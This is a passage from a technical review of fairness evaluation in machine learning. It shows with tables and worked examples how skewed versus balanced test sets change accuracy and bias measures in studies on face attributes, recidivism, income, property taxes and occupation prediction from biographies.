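where the true negative rate is one minus the false positive rate. Each rate is the accuracy in one cell, so this is cell-balanced accuracy under another name. On the attractiveness task, the plain VAE was right on 54.3% of attractive men, 81.5% of attractive women, 77.8% of men without the "attractive" label and 47.5% of women without it. The average is 65.3%.

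Its standard accuracy is higher, 70.6%, because the two cells where it does best are also the largest. *Fair Contrastive Learning for Facial Attribute Classification* (Park, Lee et al., 2022), a later paper by the same lead author, gives the number of images in each cell of CelebA's training set. Women labelled attractive and men not labelled attractive make up 70% of the set. Weighting the four cell accuracies by these counts gives 71.0%, close to the published 70.6%.

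FD-VAE's accuracies in the same four cells, in the same order, were 66.2%, 67.6%, 64.4% and 55.8%. Compared with FD-VAE, the plain VAE is about 14 points better in the majority pairings and about 10 points worse in the minority pairings. By the gain-loss condition, it therefore stays ahead even when all cells count equally, but by much less. The full results for the two models are:

| Target and protected attribute | Standard accuracy, plain VAE | Standard accuracy, FD-VAE | Lead of plain VAE | Equalized accuracy, plain VAE | Equalized accuracy, FD-VAE | Lead of plain VAE |
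|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attractive, male | 70.6% | 64.1% | 6.5 | 65.3% | 63.5% | 1.8 |
| Attractive, young | 70.9% | 65.5% | 5.4 | 69.6% | 66.0% | 3.6 |
| Wavy hair, male | 73.0% | 66.1% | 6.9 | 59.0% | 52.9% | 6.1 |
| Big nose, young | 67.2% | 63.9% | 3.3 | 64.0% | 57.7% | 6.3 |

The plain VAE performs best in every comparison. Changing the measure cuts its lead by almost three-quarters on the first task and by a third on the second. The lead hardly changes for wavy hair and nearly doubles for big noses.

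The training counts explain why the increase on big noses occurs even though equal weights are supposed to penalise bias. About 65% of the pictures show young people without big noses, and the plain VAE leads by only 2 points on these. It leads by 28 points on older people with big noses, who make up about 10%. Age and nose size go together as usual in both cells, so using age should help in both, but it helps far more in the smaller one. Equal weights raise the smaller cell's share of the score from 10% to 25%. They correct for the rarity of big noses as well as for the association with age, and on this task correcting for rarity has the larger effect.

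Two of the FD-VAE rows also contain errors. On big noses, the four published cell accuracies average 57.0%, not the reported 57.7%, which would make the plain VAE's lead 7.0 points. On attractiveness and age, the cells imply a standard accuracy of about 67%, not 65.5%, and an equalized odds gap (mean) of 4.0 points, not 1.9. If the cells are right, the plain VAE's lead on that task shrinks only from about 4.0 points to 3.7, and standard accuracy clearly exaggerated the cost of debiasing only in the first row.

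Park and colleagues claimed that FD-VAE achieved a better trade-off than earlier debiasing methods, not higher accuracy than the plain VAE. Their main comparison was with FFVAE, which splits the numbers into only two blocks, sensitive and non-sensitive. How the two methods compare again depends on the measure. On attractiveness and sex, FD-VAE beats FFVAE by 1.4 points of standard accuracy and 4.0 points of equalized accuracy. On big noses, it is 0.9 points ahead by standard accuracy but slightly behind by equalized accuracy.

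### A small gap from almost never predicting "yes"

On wavy hair, FD-VAE reduced the equal opportunity gap from 47.1 points to 13.4 and the equalized odds gap (mean) from 33.4 to 8.9. The cells show how. These are the shares of pictures that each model labelled as wavy:

| Pictures | Plain VAE | FD-VAE |
|---|---|---|
| Men with wavy hair | 5.5% | 3.8% |
| Women with wavy hair | 52.7% | 17.2% |
| Men without wavy hair | 1.3% | 2.5% |
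| Women without wavy hair | 21.0% | 6.9% |

FD-VAE almost always predicts "not wavy", even for people with wavy hair. It narrows the gap in true positive rates between women and men by missing most of the wavy-haired women whom the plain VAE recognises. It also recognises slightly fewer wavy-haired men than the plain VAE does.

A classifier that answered "not wavy" for every picture would have no gap, and its standard accuracy would still be about two-thirds. Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, use the same task and list a 68 to 32 split for the target. FD-VAE's standard accuracy is about the same as the constant classifier's, at 66.1%. On equalized accuracy, the constant classifier would score exactly 50%, and FD-VAE scores only slightly higher, at 52.9%. Equalized accuracy barely changed the plain VAE's lead on this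 task, but it showed that FD-VAE, the fairer model, had learned almost nothing about wavy hair.

To prevent this kind of levelling down, Tan and colleagues propose that a debiased classifier should narrow the gap without lowering any group's accuracy below what well-tuned ordinary training achieves. FD-VAE would not meet this requirement on wavy hair if the plain VAE were the baseline, since it does worse on men both with and without wavy hair.

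The rule compares each group's accuracy over both labels together, however, so on a skewed test set it can miss a classifier that relies only on the protected attribute. In the thousand-case example, such a classifier is right on 450 of the 500 people in each group. Its accuracy gap is therefore zero, although its equal opportunity gap is 100 points.

### UTKFace: the plain model still wins on a balanced test

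For UTKFace, Park and colleagues skewed the training data themselves. In one training set of 10,000 pictures, four-fifths of the white people were men and four-fifths of everyone else were women. In another, four-fifths of the young people were women and four-fifths of the older people were men. Gender was the protected attribute, and the models predicted ethnicity or age. The test set had 2,400 pictures split equally among the combinations of gender and label, so standard accuracy and equalized accuracy are equal.

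The plain VAE was still more accurate than FD-VAE, by 65.2% to 60.3% on ethnicity and by 60.7% to 54.1% on age. Each accuracy has a standard error of about one point, so neither difference is likely to be due to the chance selection of test pictures. FD-VAE was much fairer, with an equalized odds gap (mean) of 1.1 points instead of 17.4 on ethnicity, and 2.9 instead of 29.8 on age.

The last two columns reweight the published cells to match the training skew, which gives the results a skewed test set would have produced. This assumes equal numbers in the two ethnic groups and in the two age groups.

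| Target | Balanced test, plain VAE | Balanced test, FD-VAE | Four-to-one test, plain VAE | Four-to-one test, FD-VAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethnicity | 65.2% | 60.3% | 70.5% | 60.7% |
| Age | 60.7% | 54.1% | 69.7% | 54.4% |

Without balancing, the plain VAE's lead would have been about 10 points on ethnicity instead of 5, and 15 on age instead of 7. FD-VAE's score hardly changes, as expected of a model that makes little use of gender. Balancing removed at least half of the plain model's advantage, the part that came from bias, and the rest is a real difference in skill. FD-VAE recognised only 46% of young women and 48% of young men as young, which is worse than random guessing for both groups. It seems to have lost much of the images' information about age when it removed gender.

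A debiased model therefore isn't always more accurate than an ordinary one on a balanced test set, though it sometimes is. Park and colleagues (2022) give an example with pictures of cats and dogs. In the training pictures, black cats outnumbered white cats five to one, and white dogs outnumbered black dogs by the same ratio. On a balanced test set of 2,400 pictures, three debiasing methods were both fairer and more accurate than their ordinary counterparts.

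### Balanced tests under stronger correlation

Four or five to one is a mild skew. Reddy, Sharma and colleagues trained about 3,000 models for *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Algorithms in Representation Learning through Fairness Metrics* (2021) to test the effect of stronger skews. They used handwritten digits instead of faces because they could set the association between the target and the protected attribute exactly. The target was whether a digit was even or odd, and the protected attribute was whether its background was blue or red. Every test set was balanced. The table gives test accuracy for three levels of skew in the training data.

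| Training method | No association | Nine to one | 99 to one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary convolutional network | 96% | 88% | 56% |
| LAFTR, best variant | 97% | 92% | 67% |
| FFVAE | 91% | 71% | 51% |

LAFTR trains a network against an adversary that is trained to predict the protected attribute from the network's internal features. At 99 to one, this reduced the equalized odds gap (mean) from the ordinary network's 88 points to 66, which is still large. FFVAE's gap was 97 points, and its score of 51% is about what a classifier using only the background would get.

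These figures somewhat overstate how well the debiasing methods perform. Reddy and colleagues tried several settings for each method and reported the best test result on each measure separately. A method with more settings has more chances of a good score, and its best accuracy and smallest gap may come from different models. The researchers tried LAFTR with five adversary strengths, while the ordinary network had no such setting.

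Reddy and colleagues also checked whether debiasing had removed the protected attribute from the features. They trained each method at a skew of 99 to one, and a new classifier could still identify the background colour from the method's features at least 96% of the time. They suspect that the methods reduce bias mainly by balancing the groups in their loss functions, not by removing the information.

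The benchmark also used the Adult income data, with age as the protected attribute. In the version where age and income were most correlated, people under 30 made up 6% of high earners and 36% of low earners in training. CFAIR, another adversarial method, scored 80% on the balanced test set, nine points above an ordinary network. CFAIR also gives the two income classes equal weight in training, which suits a test set with equal classes. A variant without that weighting scored 75%, so the adversary contributed less than nine points. Subsampling left only 908 people in the balanced test set.

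### Later papers keep one convention for each dataset

Papers still evaluate the two face datasets differently, but equalized accuracy has mostly disappeared. Park and colleagues dropped it from their own 2022 paper, which reports plain accuracy on CelebA's original test set and on a completely balanced test set for UTKFace. The paper's CelebA accuracy therefore includes the reward for bias, unlike its UTKFace accuracy.

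The 2022 paper also reran FD-VAE with a stronger image network, ResNet-18. On attractiveness and sex, its standard accuracy rose from 64.1% to 76.9%, 2.7 points below ordinary training. But its equalized odds gap (mean) also rose, from 4.9 points to 15.1. The original model may have been fairer partly because its features carried little information about either attribute.

Without cell accuracies or equalized accuracy, readers can't tell how close a method is to giving every picture the same answer. One of the 2022 tasks is to detect bags under the eyes, which about 80% of the training pictures lack. If the test set is similar, a classifier that always answers "no" would be right about 80% of the time and have no gap. The eight methods in the paper score between 78% and 84% on this target. The best of them are useful, since they combine accuracy of about 83.5% with gaps of three points or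 less. But one rival method has an accuracy of 79% and a moderate gap, which is worse on both measures than always answering "no" would be.

*AIM-Fair* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) follows the same convention and adds worst-cell accuracy. The researchers train a classifier on real pictures, 90% of them in majority pairings, then adjust it on synthetic faces from an image generator, with equal numbers in every cell. In the second step, they update only the parameters that respond strongly to the bias and weakly to the difference between real and synthetic pictures. They test on CelebA's whole original test set and on a balanced UTKFace set of 3,200 pictures.

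Zhao and colleagues publish cell accuracies, so it is possible to fill in the missing measure. With smiling as the target and sex as the protected attribute, the results on CelebA are:

| Measure on CelebA | Ordinary training | AIM-Fair |
|---|---|---|
| Standard accuracy | 89.7% | 89.0% |
| Equalized accuracy, calculated from the cells | 87.2% | 88.5% |
| Worst-cell accuracy | 71.5% | 84.2% |
| Equalized odds gap (maximum) | 23.8 | 6.1 |

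Equalized accuracy works here as Park and colleagues intended. The debiased classifier is slightly worse by standard accuracy but slightly better by equalized accuracy, so the apparent loss of accuracy from debiasing was again a product of the test set. On the balanced UTKFace set, ordinary training and AIM-Fair were roughly level, scoring 88.9% and 88.3%, a difference of about one standard error.

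Comparing the gaps in AIM-Fair with those in other papers requires care. AIM-Fair defines the equalized odds gap as the mean of two differences, but its published values match the larger difference. For ordinary training, the table lists 23.8 points, while the mean would be 19.4.

Papers from 2026 mostly follow the convention. *SHaSaM* (2026), which trains on deliberately difficult combinations of examples, uses plain accuracy on CelebA and fully balanced validation and test sets for UTKFace. It reports 81.3% on attractiveness and sex, against 79.6% for ordinary training, with a much smaller gap. A debiased model can therefore be more accurate even on a test set that favours biased models. Part of the improvement probably comes from contrastive training, which teaches a network to give similar features to pictures with the same label. Contrastive training without debiasing already reaches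 80.5% in the same comparison. *FairSplit* (2026) also uses the official CelebA split, with its 19,962 test pictures, in its experiments on large pretrained models.

Tan and colleagues look at accuracy group by group instead. They compared a dozen debiasing methods on seven image datasets and found that most did not significantly beat carefully tuned ordinary training. Data augmentation, a standard technique that randomly alters the training images, was more dependable. A poorly tuned baseline can therefore make debiasing look better than it is, which is the opposite of the distortion a skewed test set can cause.

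Jung, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, use both skewed and balanced test sets on CelebA. They measure accuracy and the maximum equalized odds gap on the original test pictures, with blond hair as the target. To measure counterfactual fairness, they edited pictures to change the person's apparent sex and counted how often the prediction changed. They chose 720 pictures in equal cells, four times the 180 blond men in the test split. Human reviewers rejected the poor edits, leaving 230. One method cut the share of changed predictions from 10.3% to 2.5%, but its equalized odds gap on the original test set rose from 47 points to 51.

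Jung and colleagues also use standard accuracy to limit which models they compare. When choosing settings for a method, they consider only those that keep at least 98% of the ordinary classifier's accuracy. The Group DRO classifier that Wei and colleagues trained on the same hair-colour task would fail this screen because it kept only 97.1% of the ordinary classifier's standard accuracy, even though it did far better than the ordinary classifier when all cells counted equally.

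## Recidivism and income data: whether a fairness constraint costs accuracy

A fairness constraint is a rule that a developer requires a classifier to satisfy, such as having the same false positive rate for every group. Many researchers hold that such rules must reduce accuracy. They argue that a constraint limits the developer to classifiers that comply with it, and the most accurate of these can match but never beat the most accurate of all available classifiers.

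In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) estimated how much a fairness constraint reduces crime prevention, using COMPAS court records from Broward County, Florida. They trained a model on 3,377 defendants to predict who would be arrested for a violent crime within two years, then compared rules that each detain 30% of defendants before trial. The rule that prevents the most crime applies one risk threshold to everyone. It detains 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among defendants who were not later arrested for a violent crime, it detains 32% of Black defendants and 14% of white defendants. Removing these differences requires a separate threshold for each group, so the court releases some higher-risk people and detains lower-risk people in their place.

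| Constraint | Detainees whom the single threshold would release | Estimated rise in violent crime by released defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates (demographic parity) | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates at similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

The argument holds only if the test population is the one the developer optimised for. Corbett-Davies and colleagues met this condition by randomly splitting a single dataset into training and test data. On a population with a different mix of people, the constrained classifier may be more accurate than the unconstrained one.

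### The same classifier on two datasets

Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, trace the price to a difference in separability, meaning how well the features distinguish positives from negatives within a group. They measure it by Chernoff information. If P₀ is the distribution of features among a group's negatives and P₁ the distribution among its positives, then

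C(P₀, P₁) = −min over *u* between 0 and 1 of log Σ P₀(*x*)^(1−*u*) P₁(*x*)^*u*

The sum measures how much the two distributions overlap. It is 1 if they are identical, which makes C zero, and shrinks as they move apart. When half the group is positive, the best possible classifier has an error rate of at most e^(−C). For two normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, C is one eighth of the squared distance between their averages.

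The paper's example uses exam scores with a standard deviation of 1. In the privileged group, unqualified people average 0 and qualified people average 4, so C is 2. In the unprivileged group, the averages are 1 and 4, so C is 9/8. Because half of each group is qualified, the most accurate cut-off is midway between the averages, at 2 for the privileged group and 2.5 for the unprivileged group. The paper gives 1.5 for the unprivileged group, apparently by mistake. The cut-offs of 2 and 2.5 reject 2.3% of qualified people in the privileged group and 6.7% in the unprivileged group.

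Lowering the unprivileged group's cut-off to 2 closes the equal opportunity gap but lets more unqualified people through. If unqualified people in this group averaged 0 instead of 1, a cut-off of 2 would be the most accurate. The table gives this group's error rates, calculated from the normal distributions.

| Cut-off and data | Qualified people rejected | Unqualified people accepted | Accuracy |
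|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5, given data | 6.7% | 6.7% | 93.3% |
| 2, given data | 2.3% | 15.9% | 90.9% |
| 2, alternative data | 2.3% | 2.3% | 97.7% |

The last two rows describe the same classifier. The fairness constraint lowers accuracy in this group by 2.4 points on the given data, but not on the alternative data. Dutta and colleagues call the alternative an ideal distribution and prove that one always exists when the groups differ in separability. The fair classifier is also the most accurate one on this distribution, and the unprivileged group is as separable as the privileged one. They construct it by multiplying powers of the original distributions, P₀^(1−*w*) P₁^*w*, and rescaling the result. When the distributions are normal, this only moves the average, and in the example *w* = −1/3 moves it from 1 to 0.

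### Whether the ideal distribution is real

The existence of an ideal distribution is weak evidence for the fair classifier, because much less fair classifiers have one too. For example, a cut-off of 3 for the unprivileged group rejects 15.9% of its qualified members on the given data. This cut-off would be the most accurate if the group's unqualified members averaged 1 and its qualified members averaged 5. C would then be 2 and the cut-off would reject 2.3% of qualified people, both as in the privileged group. This alternative arguably fits the usual account of disadvantage better, since it would mean that capable people scored below their ability. Dutta and colleagues' own ideal distribution lowers the scores of unqualified people and leaves those of qualified people unchanged.

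Dutta and colleagues acknowledge that ideal distributions are not unique. Among those that make the fair classifier optimal, they suggest choosing the one closest to the given data, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. In the exam example, if only normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1 are allowed, the closest pair has averages of 0.5 and 3.5. A cut-off of 2 is optimal for this pair, but it rejects 6.7% of qualified people in the disadvantaged group, compared with 2.3% in the privileged group, so the classifier is no longer fair on the ideal data. Choosing the closest distribution is also the analyst's preference, and it doesn't reveal what people would have scored without the disadvantage.

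The theory also assumes some of what one might want it to show. Dutta and colleagues suppose that there would be no trade-off if people's true abilities could be observed, and that the recorded labels are correct. In *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research*, Cooper and Abrams (2021) object that papers blaming the trade-off on noisier measurement of disadvantaged groups rarely, if ever, support this with data. They also object to treating labels as true when past discrimination may have shaped them. On the school records in *ABCFair* (2024), for example, fairness and accuracy trade off when measured against biased labels, but both improve when measured against unbiased ones.

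Dutta and colleagues also prove that a new feature increases a group's separability exactly when it carries information about the label that the existing features lack. Suppose the unprivileged group takes a second exam, on which unqualified people average 1 and qualified people average 2. Equal opportunity then reduces accuracy in that group by 1.6 points instead of 2.4. Cooper and Abrams point out that collecting more data on disadvantaged people adds to the surveillance they already face. Dutta and colleagues reply that job applicants often want to give more information, for instance in an interview, and that a developer can collect it from every group.

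### When a constraint helps on a different population

In *Does enforcing fairness mitigate biases caused by subpopulation shift?*, Maity, Yurochkin and colleagues (2020) assume that the training data contain the wrong mix of groups for the target population the classifier will serve. They need no hypothetical feature distributions. The classifier's average error within each cell (a combination of label and group) is the same in the training data and the target population, as it is when an evaluator resamples by cell. Overall error therefore differs between the two only because the cells' shares differ.

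The simplest constraint requires the same error rate in both groups. Suppose ordinary training gives error rates of *e*₁ in the majority and a higher *e*₀ in the minority, while constrained training gives *f* in both. The constrained classifier makes fewer errors on the target population if

majority's share of the target population < (*e*₀ − *f*)/(*e*₀ − *e*₁)

If ordinary training has an error rate of 5% on the majority and 25% on the minority, and constrained training has 12% on both, the constraint improves overall accuracy when the majority makes up less than 65% of the population. In a population that is 90% majority, the overall error rate is 7% with ordinary training and 12% with constrained training. In an evenly split population, the rates are 15% and 12%. If the constraint raises the error rate for both groups, it lowers overall accuracy whatever the mix.

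Equalized odds can also do harm, even when the best classifier for the target population satisfies it. Maity and colleagues show this with a geometric counterexample, but a made-up choice between three classifiers also illustrates it. In this example, two groups are equally large, and positives make up 10% of each in the training data but 50% in the target population.

| Classifier | Error on positives, groups 1 and 2 | Error on negatives, groups 1 and 2 | Training error | Target error |
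|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 10%, 10% | 10%, 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Cautious | 60%, 60% | 2%, 2% | 7.8% | 31% |
| Unequal | 20%, 60% | 5%, 2% | 7.2% | 22% |

Without a constraint, the developer picks the unequal classifier because it has the lowest training error. Equalized odds rules it out, so the developer switches to the cautious one, which misses most positives in both groups. The constraint raises the target error from 22% to 31%, although the even classifier is fair and would have achieved 10%. Equalized odds can't correct for the shortage of positives in the training data because it only limits differences between groups.

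If the label shares are right and only the group shares are wrong, the constraint works much better. A classifier that satisfies equalized odds has one error rate for all positives and one for all negatives, so

error = P(Y = 1) × error on positives + P(Y = 0) × error on negatives

This formula does not include group shares. When the training data and the target population have the same label shares, every fair classifier therefore has the same error on both, so the best fair classifier in training is also the best fair one for the target population. If the best classifier for the target population is fair, constrained training finds it, however distorted the mix of groups. Maity and colleagues' full theorem gives a necessary and sufficient condition, which also allows differences in label shares small enough that the same classifier remains best.

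The hardest assumption to satisfy is that the best classifier for the target population is fair. It can fail when the same label is associated with different features in different groups, as in the presentation shift that Pfohl and colleagues describe. Training with a fairness constraint then can't find the best classifier, though it might still do better than ordinary training.

In a simulation that met the conditions closely, Maity and colleagues shrank one group from half of the training data to 2%, keeping half of each group positive. On a target population with equal numbers in each of the four combinations of group and label, the constrained classifier's accuracy hardly changed. The ordinary classifier's accuracy fell to about 75% when the smaller group's share was 2%, because it misclassified one whole combination. On data with the training mix, the ordinary classifier could be more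 accurate than the constrained one once the smaller group's share was 20% or less. The ordinary classifier fitted the larger group, whose features differed from the smaller group's. It was not using group membership as a shortcut, since membership did not predict the label.

### COMPAS and Adult

Maity and colleagues then tested the theory on COMPAS, with reoffending as the label. They sorted defendants into four groups by sex and by whether they were white, and trained two versions of an algorithm that combines several logistic regressions. The fair version had to keep violations of equalized odds within a tight limit, while the ordinary version had a limit too loose to have any effect.

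They repeated the experiment on 100 random splits, with 70% of the data for training and 30% for testing, and scored each classifier on two test sets. The first kept the original mix of people. The second was a subsample of the test data in which the four groups were equally large but the share of reoffenders stayed the same. They used the same setup on the Adult income data.

| Data and test set | Fair classifier | Ordinary classifier | Advantage of fair classifier |
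|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, original mix | 66.0% | 66.8% | −0.8 |
| COMPAS, equal groups | 65.2% | 63.4% | +1.8 |
| Adult, original mix | 84.3% | 84.7% | −0.4 |
| Adult, equal groups | 85.2% | 84.8% | +0.4 |

The ranking reverses on both datasets. The label shares stayed the same, so the reversal cannot come from a change in how common reoffending or high income is, whereas with equal cells it could. But the differences are small. Accuracy varied by about one point between COMPAS splits and by up to half a point between Adult splits, so a single split could easily have given the opposite ranking, especially on Adult.

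The experiment also omits an obvious baseline, an ordinary classifier trained on data weighted to match the target population. Weighting addresses the distorted mix directly and might do just as well without a fairness constraint, but unlike the constraint, it requires knowing the target population's group shares.

The COMPAS result doesn't refute Corbett-Davies and colleagues' estimate. Their rules are for Broward County's actual mix of defendants, and on that mix Maity and colleagues' fair classifier lost accuracy too. A test set with equal groups has as many white women as non-white men, unlike the defendants a court sees. Maity and colleagues expect real populations to move towards the balanced mix as society becomes less unjust, but they offer no evidence that the mix of defendants is changing in this way. Maity and colleagues' result is more useful to a developer whose training data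 under-represent people the classifier will serve.

### Mapping accuracy against bias

Comparing two classifiers gives only two points on the trade-off. Jaramillo, Squires and Togelius (2024), in *Understanding trade-offs in classifier bias with quality-diversity optimization*, looked for the most accurate classifier at many levels of bias. Quality-diversity optimization is an evolutionary search method that keeps a varied collection of good solutions. The search repeatedly altered the weights of small neural networks and placed each network on a grid with two axes. One axis was the share of women predicted positive divided by the share of men predicted positive, and the other was the same ratio for age or race. The search kept the most accurate network it found for each square of the grid.

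The researchers counted a network as fair if both ratios were between 0.8 and 1.25. These limits come from US guidelines on hiring and promotion, which generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The researchers drew samples with different biases from a dataset of company promotions and from the Adult dataset.

| Sample | Women's positive rate ÷ men's, in the data | Same ratio, most accurate network | Accuracy, most accurate network | Accuracy, best fair network |
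|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promotions, equal rates | 1.00 | 1.27 | 65.5% | 64.4% |
| Promotions, men favoured | 0.54 | 0.24 | 68.8% | 64.8% |
| Promotions, men favoured and twice as numerous | 0.52 | 0.26 | 68.9% | 64.6% |
| Adult, equal rates | 1.00 | 0.93 | 84.5% | 84.5% |
| Adult, original rates | 0.35 | 0.34 | 84.8% | 83.3% |

On the biased samples, the most accurate networks clustered where their predictions mirrored the bias in the data. On Adult the match is almost exact. On the promotion data the winning networks went further, predicting promotion for women about a quarter as often as for men when the true ratio was about a half. Fairness cost about four points on the promotion samples that favoured men and 1.5 points on Adult with its original rates. (In another promotion sample, the bias appeared only in combinations of sex and age, and the cost was 0.7 points.)

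Some loss of accuracy was unavoidable because the fairness rule is a form of demographic parity, which even a perfect classifier can fail. In the sample that favoured men, 65% of men and 35% of women were promoted. To pass, a perfect classifier would have to wrongly predict promotion for another 17% of the women, which would lower its accuracy by 8.5 points.

The small differences in the table deserve little weight because Jaramillo and colleagues measured accuracy on the same cases that guided the search, with no separate test set. The fairness constraint also appeared to lower accuracy by 1.1 points on the promotion sample with equal rates, where bias in the rates can't explain the drop. Chance or an incomplete search could produce a difference of that size.

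### Property taxes

In these comparisons, the classifiers had the same information with and without the constraint. In *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent*, Smith, Harvey and colleagues (2026) studied how accuracy and fairness change when a public agency's models get better information. US counties tax homes in proportion to an assessed value, which is supposed to match the market price. Assessors tend to overvalue cheap homes and undervalue expensive ones, so owners of cheap homes pay a higher tax rate relative to market value. This makes the tax regressive, and Smith and colleagues use three measures of regressivity to assess unfairness. They measure accuracy mainly by the average percentage error against the sale price.

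Poor information can cause both problems at once. An assessor who knew nothing about two homes worth $100,000 and $300,000 might value both at $200,000. One owner would pay tax on twice the home's value and the other on two-thirds of it. One of the regressivity measures captures this with the slope of a line relating log(assessment/price) to log(price):

slope = covariance of log assessment and log price / variance of log price − 1

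The slope is zero for a proportional tax, negative for a regressive one, and −1 if every home gets the same assessment. Smith and colleagues show that if a new model has a smaller mean squared error on the log scale, the same average prediction and at least as wide a spread of predictions, its slope must be higher, so the tax is less regressive. A more accurate model can still be more regressive if its predictions are much less spread out.

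To see which happens in practice, they used 26 million home sales from 2018 to 2023, covering 2,844 of 3,007 counties. They trained models for each county on earlier sales, tested them on the most recent year, and ran two experiments:

- **More property features.** They compared linear models that used three features of each home with models that used up to 12 more. Accuracy and fairness both changed significantly in 908 of 2,059 counties. Both improved in 907 of them.
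- **Census data.** They compared models that used existing assessments and the date of sale with models that also used public data about the neighbourhood. Both measures changed significantly in 238 of 1,619 counties, all in states that do not cap annual increases in assessments. Both improved in 229 counties, and the other nine showed a trade-off.

Trade-offs were therefore rare in counties where the new information clearly changed both measures, but in most counties it did not clearly change both. Smith and colleagues also describe how a common practice, appealing property assessments, can produce a trade-off. In Cook County, Illinois, owners of the most expensive fifth of homes appealed their assessments at four times the rate of owners of the cheapest fifth. Successful appeals correct real errors, but mostly errors that hurt owners of expensive homes, so they can make assessments more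 accurate while making the tax more regressive.

Nobody imposed a fairness constraint in these experiments or rebalanced the test sales. The joint gains are compatible with the argument that a constraint can't improve on the best available model, because the counties' models were not the best available. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that trade-offs may be more common where assessors are already close to the limit of what their data allow.

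The measures of accuracy and fairness also both treat the sale price as a home's true value. Smith and colleagues cite research finding that homes in majority-Black neighbourhoods are appraised at the time of sale at as much as 23% less than comparable homes elsewhere. A model that predicted these lower prices perfectly would score as both accurate and fair. Smith and colleagues argue that bringing assessments closer to sale prices would still help owners in these neighbourhoods, who currently pay too much tax even relative to those prices. In their models, adding census data lowered average assessments in neighbourhoods where more than about 30% of residents were Black.

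## Predicting occupations from biographies: a gender gap that reverses

In the recidivism and income experiments, changing the test set changed which of two classifiers was more accurate. *Choose Your Lenses* (Orgad and Belinkov, 2022) kept a single classifier and changed only the test set, and one of its measures of gender bias went from strongly positive to strongly negative.

The classifier reads a short biography and predicts the person's occupation. Because recruiters increasingly use software to find candidates online, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) collected the biographies for *Bias in Bios*. They searched a public archive of web pages for text that begins with a name and an occupation, such as "Nancy Lee is a registered nurse". They inferred gender from the pronouns and removed the opening sentence, so a classifier has to work out the occupation from the rest. The dataset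 has 397,340 biographies in 28 occupations, from 118,400 professors to 1,406 rappers. Women make up 91% of the nurses but 15% of the surgeons and 10% of the rappers.

De-Arteaga and colleagues subtracted men's true positive rate from women's in each occupation. For their simplest classifier, this gap correlated with women's share of the occupation at 0.85, so the classifier tended to miss women in male-dominated jobs and men in female-dominated ones. Deleting first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" reduced the correlation only to 0.74. Their test set kept the original gender mix, but balancing it would not have changed the result, apart from noise, because balancing does not change true positive rates.

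### One classifier, three test sets

Orgad and Belinkov fine-tuned RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, on biographies with the original gender mix. They scored it on the original test set and on two balanced versions, one subsampled and one oversampled. Both balanced versions have equal numbers of women and men within each occupation, but the occupations still differ in size.

They measured the gaps between women and men in true positive rate, false positive rate and precision. Here, precision is the share of people assigned to an occupation who really work in it. For each kind of gap they report the sum of the absolute gaps over all occupations, and the correlation between the gap (women minus men) and women's share of the occupation in the training data. They also report three statistical measures, all of which are zero for a perfectly fair classifier:

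- **Independence** compares the predicted occupations of each gender with those of everyone.
- **Separation** makes the same comparison among people with the same true occupation.
- **Sufficiency** compares the true occupations of people with the same predicted occupation.

| Measure | Original | Oversampled | Subsampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate gaps, correlation | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
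| True positive rate gaps, sum | 2.35 | 2.41 | 2.38 |
| False positive rate gaps, correlation | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| False positive rate gaps, sum | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Precision gaps, correlation | 0.71 | −0.80 | −0.89 |
| Precision gaps, sum | 1.87 | 2.59 | 3.69 |
| Separation | 2.27 | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| Sufficiency | 1.94 | 0.74 | 9.15 |
| Independence | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

On the original test set, the classifier's precision for women relative to men rises with the share of women in the occupation, but on the balanced sets it falls. The average gap in precision grows from about 7 points per occupation on the original set to 13 on the subsampled balanced set.

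### Why the precision gap changes sign

A made-up example with two occupations can reproduce the reversal. Suppose a test set has 900 female and 100 male nurses, and 500 female and 500 male physicians. The classifier correctly labels 95% of the female nurses and 80% of the male ones. It wrongly labels 15% of the female physicians as nurses, but only 5% of the male ones. These four rates stay fixed throughout the example.

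| Test set | Women called nurses: right, wrong | Men called nurses: right, wrong | Women's precision | Men's precision | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 855, 75 | 80, 25 | 91.9% | 76.2% | +15.7 |
| Oversampled, 900 nurses of each gender | 855, 75 | 720, 25 | 91.9% | 96.6% | −4.7 |
| Subsampled, 100 nurses of each gender | 95, 75 | 80, 25 | 55.9% | 76.2% | −20.3 |

Writing precision as odds makes the cause easier to see. For each gender,

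odds that a "nurse" prediction is right = (nurses / non-nurses) × (true positive rate / false positive rate)

The second factor is 6.3 for women and 16 for men, because the classifier predicts "nurse" too often for women. On the original test set, the first factor is 1.8 for women and 0.2 for men. This ninefold advantage outweighs the classifier's bias, so women have higher precision. Balancing makes the first factor equal for both genders, so the remaining gap comes only from the classifier's bias. Orgad and Belinkov give the same explanation for their result.

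A classifier with no gender bias would also have a precision gap on the original test set. If it recognised 90% of nurses and mistook 10% of physicians for nurses, whatever their gender, its precision would be 94.2% for women and 64.3% for men. Replacing the biased classifier with this one would widen the gap from 16 points to 30. On either balanced set, the unbiased classifier would have no gap.

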